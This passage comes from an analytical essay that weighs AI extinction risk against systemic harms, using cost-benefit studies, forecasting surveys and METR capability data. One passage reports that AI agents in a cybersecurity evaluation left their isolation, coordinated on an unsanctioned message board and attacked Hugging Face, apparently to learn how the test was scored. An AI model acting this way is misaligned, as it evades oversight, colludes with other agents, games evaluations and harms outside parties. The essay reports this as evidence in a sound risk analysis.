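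Their package would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They expect it to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion. They assume the government pays the full cost at the start and sees the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion, still well above the cost.

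The package would break even if it cut the risk by 0.062 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the 1.85%. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the cut than 0.1. If the cut is 0.5 points, a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

Almost all of the money is for defenses against pandemics, such as vaccines, protective equipment and monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures would be worthwhile even if they only made outbreaks like Covid-19 less frequent. Someone who thinks AI will never kill anyone could therefore support nearly the whole package.

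AI risk needs a separate calculation. On their cautious inputs, spending $10 billion breaks even if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. Ord's estimate of a 10% AI risk over the century is about 1.05% per decade, so the money would have to remove only 0.15% of that risk. For a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.01% per decade, it would have to remove 15%. If the money could remove 1% of the risk, the limit would be an AI risk of about 0.15% over the decade.

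Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of this case because they think no democracy would keep a policy that gave those generations full weight. Such a policy would require extreme sacrifices from citizens in return for tiny reductions in risk.

### Effectiveness is an assumption

Neither study measures how much risk the money would remove. Jones's 50% lies in the middle of a range from 0% to 99%, and is not based on any record of what safety research has achieved. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call that "a low bar", and it may be, but the thought experiment restates their estimate of 0.1 percentage points without giving evidence for it.

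Their assumptions also differ widely. If the GDP in Jones's model is that of the United States, about $31 trillion, the first $1 billion would remove about 0.001% of the extinction risk. Shulman and Thornley's package removes 5.4% of the risk it targets for $400 billion, or about 0.013% per billion, which is twelve times as much. With their preferred estimate, a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, it is 60 times as much. Their risks include pandemics and nuclear war, but nobody has shown that AI risk is harder to reduce by that factor.

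Jones's curve may understate the effect of small sums. Jones derives the effect of the first billion from a guess about the effect of a whole year's GDP, but the first billion could achieve much more than a 31,000th of that effect if some cheap measure, such as a better test for dangerous behavior, worked well. This would lower the limit. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter raised the opposite worry, asking what Jones had assumed about risk reduction per dollar and pointing out that people in the field often accuse each other of making the danger worse.

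Later studies have not solved this. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) calculates the benefit of halving all human-made catastrophic risks, but takes the halving as given. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. In the model, moving some computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous scenario, while customers lose about two months' worth of services.

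A catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control, which need not mean extinction. Even so, the policy removes between 32% and 44% of the risk, while Jones expects spending a whole year's GDP to remove 25%. Gan says the results are based on "risk judgments", not estimated probabilities, so a skeptic or anyone who finds those judgments too gloomy can reject them.

It is also unclear what the money would pay for. The economist Danial Lashkari makes this point about Jones's paper in his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He notes that the costs of fighting Covid-19 were well defined, whereas most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how fast AI develops. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, arguing that the only known way to reduce the risk is to slow AI's progress dramatically, and that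 this won't happen because AI is too valuable.

If Gans is right about the method, a model should count the benefits lost when reducing the risk slows AI. Jones's spending model leaves these out, but his earlier model, from 2024, includes them. In that model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. A person whose satisfaction rises by the same amount with every doubling of income would accept a 33% chance. Someone who gets less satisfaction from extra wealth would accept 2% or less, but could accept 25% if AI also halved death rates from disease.

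In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use a different model and reach a much lower figure. Their planner, who wants the best outcome for society, tolerates an immediate, one-off extinction risk only below 0.28%. Even at the lowest risks that AI experts give, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to guarantee a good outcome, though a remedy that didn't guarantee one would be worth less.

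### What a life costs to save

A value of $10 million per life makes safety spending look good, because few ways of saving lives cost so much. Governments have not applied that value to other threats of extinction. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looked at American spending on asteroid defense, including a 2022 mission that changed the path of a harmless asteroid. By a rough calculation, about $3 billion lowered the ten-year chance that an asteroid would wipe out the US population by 0.0012 percentage points. That spending prevented about 4,100 expected deaths, at roughly $0.75 million each.

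The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, for a life with 30 years left. Using Chevalier's figure would multiply the limit by ten, to about 24% over the decade in matched units, but she does not recommend this. She says Jones's main conclusion seems "incontrovertible" and offers several reasons why governments might spend too little. Voters may misjudge small probabilities, and each country can leave the cost to others, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Countries have the same incentive with AI, and it is stronger because a country that holds back its own AI industry also loses income.

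She and Lashkari both question whether extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. People might think it is less bad, which would raise the limit, or far worse, because there would be no future generations. Lashkari also asks about catastrophes that kill no one, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of economic and political power. Jones's model leaves out these systemic harms.

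Comparison with global health charities is a much harder test than either American figure. Those recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, a two-thousandth of $10 million. At that price, $400 billion would save 80 million people. To match this, Shulman and Thornley's package would have to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 1.6 percentage points, out of a total risk of 1.85%. They expect a cut of 0.1 points, or 0.5 at best estimate, so the package falls far short even when lives saved outside the United States are counted.

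The AI part does better. Its $10 billion would save two million people if given to charities, and spending it on AI safety would save as many if that cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points, about 4% of the decade's AI risk on Ord's estimate. But with Jones's baseline effectiveness, charities would save more people than AI safety at any probability of extinction. Even if extinction were otherwise certain, the first $1 billion spent on AI safety would prevent about 92,000 expected deaths, while the same amount given to charities would save 200,000 people. If $1 billion removed 0.1% of the risk, as in the earlier donor example, the limit would be 2.4%.

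Defenders of the two studies can reply that the charities could not keep saving lives at $5,000 each if they were given $400 billion, because the cheapest opportunities would soon run out. They can also say that a government department already uses the value of a statistical life for cars and air pollution, so it should use the same value for AI, and that it is not choosing between a safety rule and malaria nets. Shulman and Thornley argue that their package saves American lives more cheaply than many existing rules on transport and the environment. They also try a stricter standard from medicine, $100,000 for each year of healthy life, and the package still narrowly passes, with benefits of $412 billion.

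These replies work for governments but not for a donor who can give the money to anyone. Such a donor has good reason to prefer global health to AI safety unless the safety work is very effective or future generations count. This does not yet support ranking systemic harms above extinction, because work on systemic harms must also be compared with global health. The systemic program in the donor's example prevented harm equal to one death for every $100,000 spent, so global health charities would do 20 times as much good with the same money.

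## Ranking on the condition that AI is normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor rank systemic harms above catastrophe only if AI is normal technology. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call that future the median outcome and don't try to assign it a probability.

The median outcome is a poor guide to rare disasters, and so is the most likely level of harm, which Farber warned against relying on. If the dam in the earlier example had a 40% chance of failing, the median number of deaths would be zero, but the expected number would be 400. Similarly, humanity survives in the median outcome as long as extinction is less than 50% likely. The ranking can therefore be right in the future that Narayanan and Kapoor describe but wrong when other possible futures are included.

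Their prediction also covers only a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's but people still control it. They write "We do not know" about what comes after that. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have imagined an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers. They expect AI's effects to take decades, but the probability of extinction over a century also depends on later years, about which they predict nothing.

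### Counting both cases

Let q be the credence that AI will turn out not to be normal technology at some point this century. Let a be the extinction risk over the century in that case, and b the risk if AI stays normal. The overall risk is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

p = qa + (1 − q)b

If a is above the implied limit p* and b is not, keeping p within the limit requires

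q ≤ (p* − b)/(a − b)

If normal AI cannot cause extinction (b = 0) but the other kind has a 10% chance of doing so, the donor's limit of 0.12% on p means that q can be at most about 1.2%. A donor who maximizes expected value and funds the systemic program must therefore be almost 99% sure that AI is normal technology. If the donor were only 90% sure, p would be 1%, about eight times the limit.

The table shows how the highest permissible q changes with a. The last column uses a limit of 2.4%, which would apply if the systemic program did as much good per dollar as the best global health charities.

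| Extinction risk if AI is not normal (a) | Highest q with a 0.12% limit | Highest q with a 2.4% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | any | any |
| 1% | 12% | any |
| 5% | 2.4% | 49% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 24% |
| 50% | 0.24% | 4.9% |
| 100% | 0.12% | 2.4% |

Setting b to zero favors the skeptic, because people could use perfectly controllable AI to design a pathogen or fight a war. If b is 0.05% and a is 10%, the highest q falls to about 0.7%. If b is above 0.12%, the probability of extinction exceeds the limit even for someone certain that AI is normal technology.

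The right value of a depends on what "not normal" includes. AI might transform the economy in five years instead of fifty while people stay in control of it, and this might hardly raise the risk of extinction. A skeptic who counts such futures as "not normal" should use a large q and a small a. If q is 30% and a is 0.4%, their product is only 0.12%. Someone who counts only futures in which people lose control should use a smaller q and a larger a. Critics who multiply a 30% chance of rapid change by the 10% risk of extinction from uncontrolled AI would get 3%, but neither definition supports that figure because each number assumes a different one.

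Effectiveness can also differ between the cases. If b is zero, research on extinction risk helps only if AI is not normal, and an AI far more capable than people may be very hard to make safe. If $1 billion would remove 0.01% of the risk instead of 0.1%, the limit on p would be ten times higher. The highest q would also be ten times higher, reaching 12% when a is 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor might object that q is not a real chance. They give the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 thought had about a 2% probability of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid either was or wasn't on course to hit, and further measurements settled the question. They put catastrophic misalignment in the same class of "speculative" risks. But until the measurements came in, 2% was the figure to use in deciding whether to prepare. Saying that other problems mattered more if the asteroid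 was going to miss would have been true but wouldn't have helped with that decision. The example does support paying for better measurements early, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for AI. But for AI, nobody knows which observation would settle the question, or whether it would come in time.

### Advice that allows for being wrong

The skeptics' best answer is that their policy advice already allows for a mistake about q. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and expect the first three to help whatever AI turns out to be. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as the free press and fair labor markets. The second gives governments what they need to act, including technical expertise and transparency from developers. The third includes early warning systems and defenses against known dangers.

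These measures could lower a. If early warning gave people a 50% chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, a 10% risk would fall to 5%, and the highest q would double to 2.4%. If the chance were 90%, the highest q would be 12%. But the measures are a hedge only once somebody has paid for them, so skeptics can't use a warning system to justify spending money elsewhere if their own priorities leave it unfunded.

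The fourth group includes open releases of AI models, wide access to AI for defense, and several competing regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor say these policies would help if AI is normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing them cautiously while becoming better prepared to change course.

Suppose such a measure raised a from 10% to 11%. If q is 1.2%, this would add about 0.012 percentage points to the extinction risk, or roughly a million expected deaths. If q is 10%, it would add 8.2 million expected deaths. The benefits might outweigh those deaths if wide access to AI prevented a lasting concentration of power. But the skeptic would have to argue that the benefits are that large, since this measure does not help in both cases.

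Readiness to change course also helps less with some of these measures than with others. A government can merge its regulators later, but it cannot recall a model once anyone can download it, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that nobody can control how such models spread after that. Their recommendation doesn't name an event that should trigger the change, so two governments could both follow it and react to the same evidence years apart.

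Restrictions on who may have powerful AI might help to contain a superintelligence but would do harm if AI is normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that compromise won't remove this conflict. Choosing whether to adopt such a policy depends on how likely each case is, even if no one states a number. Some of the measures they recommend would help in both cases, but their advice on open models and licensing relies on q being low.

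### Whether AI is behaving like normal technology

Evidence should raise q only if it is more likely under abnormal AI than under normal AI. Gradual progress is weak evidence either way, because the AI Futures Project, which forecasts abnormal AI, also expects no sudden jump. It compares its forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. Even weak evidence can push a skeptic who is near the limit past it. If a is 10% and q starts at 1%, evidence that is 1.25 times as likely under abnormal AI is enough. If q starts at 0.1%, the evidence would have to be about twelve times as likely.

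In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, which will study how close AI is to automating AI research. They take that prospect seriously and want early warning of it, but they don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. Most evaluations use tasks whose results are easy to verify, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, and each round will also test the normal technology view.

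Narayanan and Kapoor still expect, as they did in 2025, that people and organizations will set the pace of social change, so fast progress in AI's capabilities does not by itself refute their view. But an extinction scenario doesn't require hospitals and courts to adopt AI quickly. The AI Futures Project expects the dangerous speedup to happen inside AI companies, which face little regulation and already use their own latest models. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore good evidence against sudden mass unemployment, but much weaker evidence against a loss of control inside an AI company.

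The best-known measure of AI's progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of the tasks that a model is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

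The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could really mean anything from 12 to 62.

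METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily job. The November tests included some tasks that call for judgment. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations within a year.

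*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Skeptics can infer that test results greatly overstate what AI now does at work, but not yet that the gap is permanent. If horizons at work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 41-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 19 months. However, Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If that continues, the delay will be far longer.

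Evidence on AI research bears more directly on q. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

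Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called this the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so doubling the overall rate of progress through algorithms alone means improving them perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments and researchers' work matter about equally to improving algorithms, researchers must get four to nine times as much done. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

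Skeptics can use the same arithmetic. If researchers became ten times as productive but progress only doubled, something other than labor was holding it back, as proponents of the normal technology view would expect. But progress can accelerate despite a bottleneck that slows it, and Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent acceleration. This evidence should raise q, though readers who can't see the redacted material have little basis for saying by how much.

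The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is evidence about how well people can control AI. OpenAI agents attacked the platform during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

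Gebru and Bender argue in *主張：「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'superintelligence' getting close?") that the summer's hacking news was really about poor security, and that talk of rogue models lets companies blame their products. If they are right about this attack, it fits the normal technology view, in which the harm comes from organizations and the remedy is to hold them responsible. Nobody died, and an interest in test scores is very different from an attempt to take over the world.

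The attack still fits poorly with the 2025 essay's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a robot that stole paperclips because someone wanted them quickly would fail its early tests, and that its makers would redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. The OpenAI agents did misbehave in a test, but the test allowed them to harm an outside company. Poor security at a leading developer is also a reason to doubt that developers will control more capable agents, so even someone who agrees with Gebru and Bender should raise a. A skeptic who had put q at 5% and a at 2% was just within the donor's limit, at 0.1%, and doubling either figure would put that skeptic over it.

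## Whether skeptics can accept a very low probability

The simplest answer to Mathers is to accept the limit and say that extinction by AI is that unlikely. Few skeptics have done so with a numerical estimate, and those who have give estimates far below those of most AI experts.

### Numbers from skeptics

Narayanan and Kapoor came close to giving a number in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept much of Mathers's reasoning. They write that a 10% risk of extinction over a few decades would obviously make preventing it a top priority for society, and that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications, requiring governments to multiply their spending on the problem and consider stopping AI development. But they deny that anyone has good grounds for such figures.

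Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to giving a figure of their own in an aside about Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who had described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which implies a threshold of about 0.015%. We can't treat that as their estimate of the chance of doom, because they were describing how they use a label and gave no time period.

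Still, if a skeptic did put the extinction risk over the century at 0.015%, that estimate would be well below the donor's limit of 0.12%. It would be about twelve times the limit for rejecting the $1 billion licensing rule, though.

Other skeptics have given much lower probabilities. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad, reviewing a report on AI systems that seek power, put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. That is below every limit calculated so far for people alive today, but twice the limit of one in ten million for a donor who counts 10^14 future lives. Even Thorstad therefore needs a further argument against counting all those lives.

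### What forecasters and AI experts expect

In 2022 most AI experts gave probabilities well above the donor's limit, and superforecasters were split. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament, held from June to October that year, in which superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity studied the questions and tried to persuade one another. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. The middle half of the superforecasters ranged from almost zero to 1%, and the middle half of the AI experts from 0.25% to 12%.

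The medians come to about 0.05% per decade for superforecasters and 0.4% for AI experts if the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100. The table compares these rates with some of the limits from earlier sections, with the limits for a century divided by ten.

| Comparison | Limit per decade | Superforecasters (0.05%) | AI experts (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, in matched units | 2.4% | within | above zero, but within |
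| Donor's example, if the systemic program matches the best health charities | 0.24% | within | over |
| Shulman and Thornley's AI spending, if it removes 1% of the risk | 0.15% | within | over |
| Donor's example | 0.012% | over | over |
| The $1 billion licensing rule | 0.00012% | over | over |

The superforecasters' median was only 0.03% by 2050, so they placed nearly all of the danger in the second half of the century rather than spreading it evenly over time. If research today could reduce only the risk before 2050, a donor who agreed with them would compare 0.03% with the limit of 0.12% and could fund the systemic program. The AI experts' median was 1.1% by 2050, about nine times the limit.

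The medians also don't show how much the forecasters disagreed. At least a quarter of the superforecasters were at or below 0.12%, so a skeptic who accepts the donor's limit has the support of some skilled forecasters. But someone who doesn't know which superforecaster to believe and weights them equally should use the average of their estimates. A quarter of them gave 1% or more and another quarter gave between 0.38% and 1%, so the average is at least 0.34%, even if everyone else gave zero. For the AI experts, the average is at least 3.8%.

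The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its forecasts are dated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that tried to find out why people disagreed so much. For eight weeks, 11 people who were skeptical of the risk, nine of them superforecasters, discussed it with 11 who were concerned. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The skeptics' final median happened to equal the donor's limit exactly. Their estimate for extinction alone must have been somewhat lower, because the question also covered outcomes such as the collapse of civilization.

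These skeptics expected AI to become powerful. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, slightly higher than the concerned group's. But they assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping events in about 2450, while the concerned group expected it in 2045. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, compared with the concerned group's 40%. A skeptic can therefore give a low probability for this century and a high one for later, and many of these skeptics thought even their own figures for 2100 were worryingly high.

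The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the May and June 2026 survey of the regular panel that the institute now runs. The question was about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years, a much lower threshold than extinction. The answers depended on how fast AI advances before 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
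|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are medians for the panel's experts, and one can't derive an extinction risk from them without guessing what share of such catastrophes would kill everyone. But each catastrophe would kill at least 10% of the world's people, or 820 million, so the slow-progress figure of 2% means at least 16 million expected deaths, as many as a 0.2% chance of extinction. If safety research reduced the risk of these smaller catastrophes by the same fraction as it reduced the risk of extinction, a donor who accepted that figure would be over the 0.12% limit even if AI could never kill everyone. The rapid-progress figure is equivalent to an extinction risk of at least 1%.

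It is unclear how likely rapid progress is. When the panel started in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gave figures of 23% for rapid progress by 2030 and 28% for slow progress. Commenters pointed out that panelists had been asked to predict how the panel would later judge AI's progress, so their answers were not really probabilities, and the institute revised its report. If we use them as probabilities anyway, and assume that the risk under moderate progress is between the risks under slow and rapid progress, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is between 4% and 8%.

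Skeptics can also cite the 2026 survey, in which experts gave about a 25% chance that two more of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. If those two countries have 400 million people, and each person loses a tenth of what makes life worth living, the harm would be as bad as 40 million deaths, or 10 million in expectation. The experts' 5% risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 amounts to at least 41 million expected deaths. A skeptic could reverse the comparison by arguing that people under lasting AI surveillance would lose half the value of their lives, which would raise the expected harm to the equivalent of 50 million deaths. However, some of the 25% risk would exist without AI, so only part of that harm can be attributed to it.

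Two other surveys sound more alarming than they are. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply. More than half of the respondents also thought that AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, so they weren't choosing between the two kinds of harm. In *New paper: Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years, but a million deaths or a $100 billion loss was enough to count as catastrophic. A 10% chance of a million deaths has the same expected number of deaths as a 0.0012% chance of extinction.

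Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of extinction are probably too high. People often go into AI because they believe it will change the world, and a high estimate has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. Forecasting also attracts people who already worry about such risks. A forecaster's track record would not reveal this bias. In the 2024 essay, they imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell confidently which is better.

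This is a good reason to discount the experts' numbers, but discounting the medians for 2100 to 0.12% assumes that the superforecasters are about three times too high and the AI experts 25 times too high. A threefold error seems quite possible in a forecast like this. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons why forecasters might be too low less persuasive, and leave them out because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict freedom. That rule may suit a legislature, but a donor deciding where to send $1 billion isn't restricting anyone's freedom and has to consider errors in both directions.

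### Whether a 1% chance of high stakes is enough

Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that a 1% credence in a single model with extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, even if the other 99% goes to models with low stakes. This holds unless some other possibility has equally high stakes in the opposite direction and cancels the first.

The same averaging applies to extinction risk as to normal and abnormal AI. A skeptic who puts 99% credence in a model on which extinction is impossible, and 1% in one on which it has a 20% chance this century, has an overall probability of 0.2%, which is above the donor's limit.

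Chappell was criticizing a paper by Thorstad on the "time of perils" hypothesis, the idea that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. Whether this is true affects L, the loss if humanity dies out. If the risk stayed at 10% or 20% per century, humanity could expect to last only another five to ten centuries, and preventing one extinction would save far fewer future lives than people who emphasize the long-term future usually assume. Thorstad had concluded that the hypothesis was probably false. Chappell replied that Thorstad would have to show that a very long future is vanishingly unlikely, because even a small credence in one makes L enormous.

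On 26 December, Thorstad (2025) answered in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that strong claims about the future start with tiny probabilities and need evidence to raise them. Anyone can invent a scenario with huge stakes, such as Thorstad's "time of carols", in which everyone in the future sits tied up and listens to Christmas carols forever. Thorstad would give it a probability below 10^-100. There are countless scenarios like this, and most must be extremely improbable because they can't all come true, so giving one of them a 1% probability is a substantial claim.

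The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that imply the largest futures combine several claims. The risk must be perhaps 10% to 20% this century. It must then fall by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000 within a few centuries and stay that low for a million years or more. Thorstad thinks it isn't obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10^-15.

Thorstad's other complaint is that defenders of the long-term view make the same move repeatedly, and each use reduces the expected value. In the donor's example, if the 10^14 future lives depend on one claim with a 1% credence, the expected number is 10^12, and the limit on p falls from 0.12% to about 0.001%. If they depend on two independent claims with a 1% credence each, the limit is about 0.055%. With three such claims, the expected number is only 100 million, and the limit is back to almost 0.12%. The argument is weaker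 against people who begin with 10^52 future lives, like one blogger Thorstad quotes, because three credences of 1% still leave 10^46. Against them, Thorstad has to show that the probabilities are far below 1%.

In a comment under Thorstad's post, Chappell replied that the exception was meant for cases like the carols, which were far less credible than the time of perils. Chappell added that the 1% was only an illustration, that we can leave a hypothesis out of an expected value only if its probability is negligible, not merely low, and that Thorstad had not argued in the original paper that the probability was negligible. Chappell's post allows people to assign vanishingly low credences when they sincerely think them warranted.

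So the two agree about the arithmetic, and Thorstad is right that it doesn't determine which credence to start from. But his argument works better against a huge L than against an appreciable p. A prediction of a million years of near-perfect safety is very specific, and we have no experience of anything like it. The claim that AI will kill everyone this century is also extraordinary, but it doesn't require such prolonged good luck. Many people who build AI take that claim seriously after years of work on it, whereas no one defends the time of carols. A skeptic can reasonably use Thorstad's reasoning to keep the limit from falling to one in ten million, but needs separate evidence about AI to get p below 0.12%.

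### The chance that the skeptic's argument is wrong

Suppose a skeptic does have a detailed argument for a tiny probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the argument gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

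In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, and a reader thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, the reader would put the chance of the catastrophe at one in a thousand. Multiplying these two probabilities gives one in a million, so the reader should think the catastrophe about a thousand times more likely than the report does, and nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

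Suppose a skeptic has an argument that puts the extinction risk over the century at 0.001%, and is 95% sure that it is sound. If it were wrong, the skeptic would accept the AI experts' 3%. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.001% + 0.05 × 3%, or about 0.15%, which is above the donor's limit. The skeptic would need to be 96% sure to stay within it. A skeptic who would instead fall back on the superforecasters' 0.38% could allow a 31% chance of error and stay within the limit.

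96% is a lot of confidence to have in an argument about a century of technological change. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers would still not be retracted. Hospitals, where mistakes can kill, give the wrong dose in 1% to 2% of cases. The safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory treated the Earth's survival under constant bombardment by cosmic rays as evidence that collisions are harmless. But if such collisions usually destroyed planets, only people on the surviving planets could make this argument. The collider had been running for five years before anyone noticed and corrected the flaw. The corrected risk was still below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion was true even though the original argument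 was bad.

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a chance of between one in 100 and one in 10 that the collider's safety assessment was flawed. Skeptics about AI have no well-tested theory to work from, so putting the chance that their argument is flawed at one in 10 seems generous to them. At that error rate, the risk of extinction if their argument fails can be no more than about 1.2% over the century.

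In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) complains that people who dismiss the danger rarely estimate the chance that they are mistaken. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. One of the paper's examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted thought the risk was about one in 100.

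Price also suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per ten million flights as a crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI. This inference is hasty, because the acceptable level depends on what we would have to give up to reduce the risk, which the aviation rate doesn't show. Price's question about error is harder for skeptics to avoid.

One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, so dropping it is no more dangerous than holding it. They accept that their paper may be wrong, but even someone who thought it 90% likely to be wrong should raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

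Skeptics can still reach a very low probability if they have several arguments that would not all fail for the same reason. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider included three such arguments: that any black holes would evaporate at once, that any stable enough to last would keep an electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, cosmic rays would already have made black holes that destroyed dense stars we can still see.

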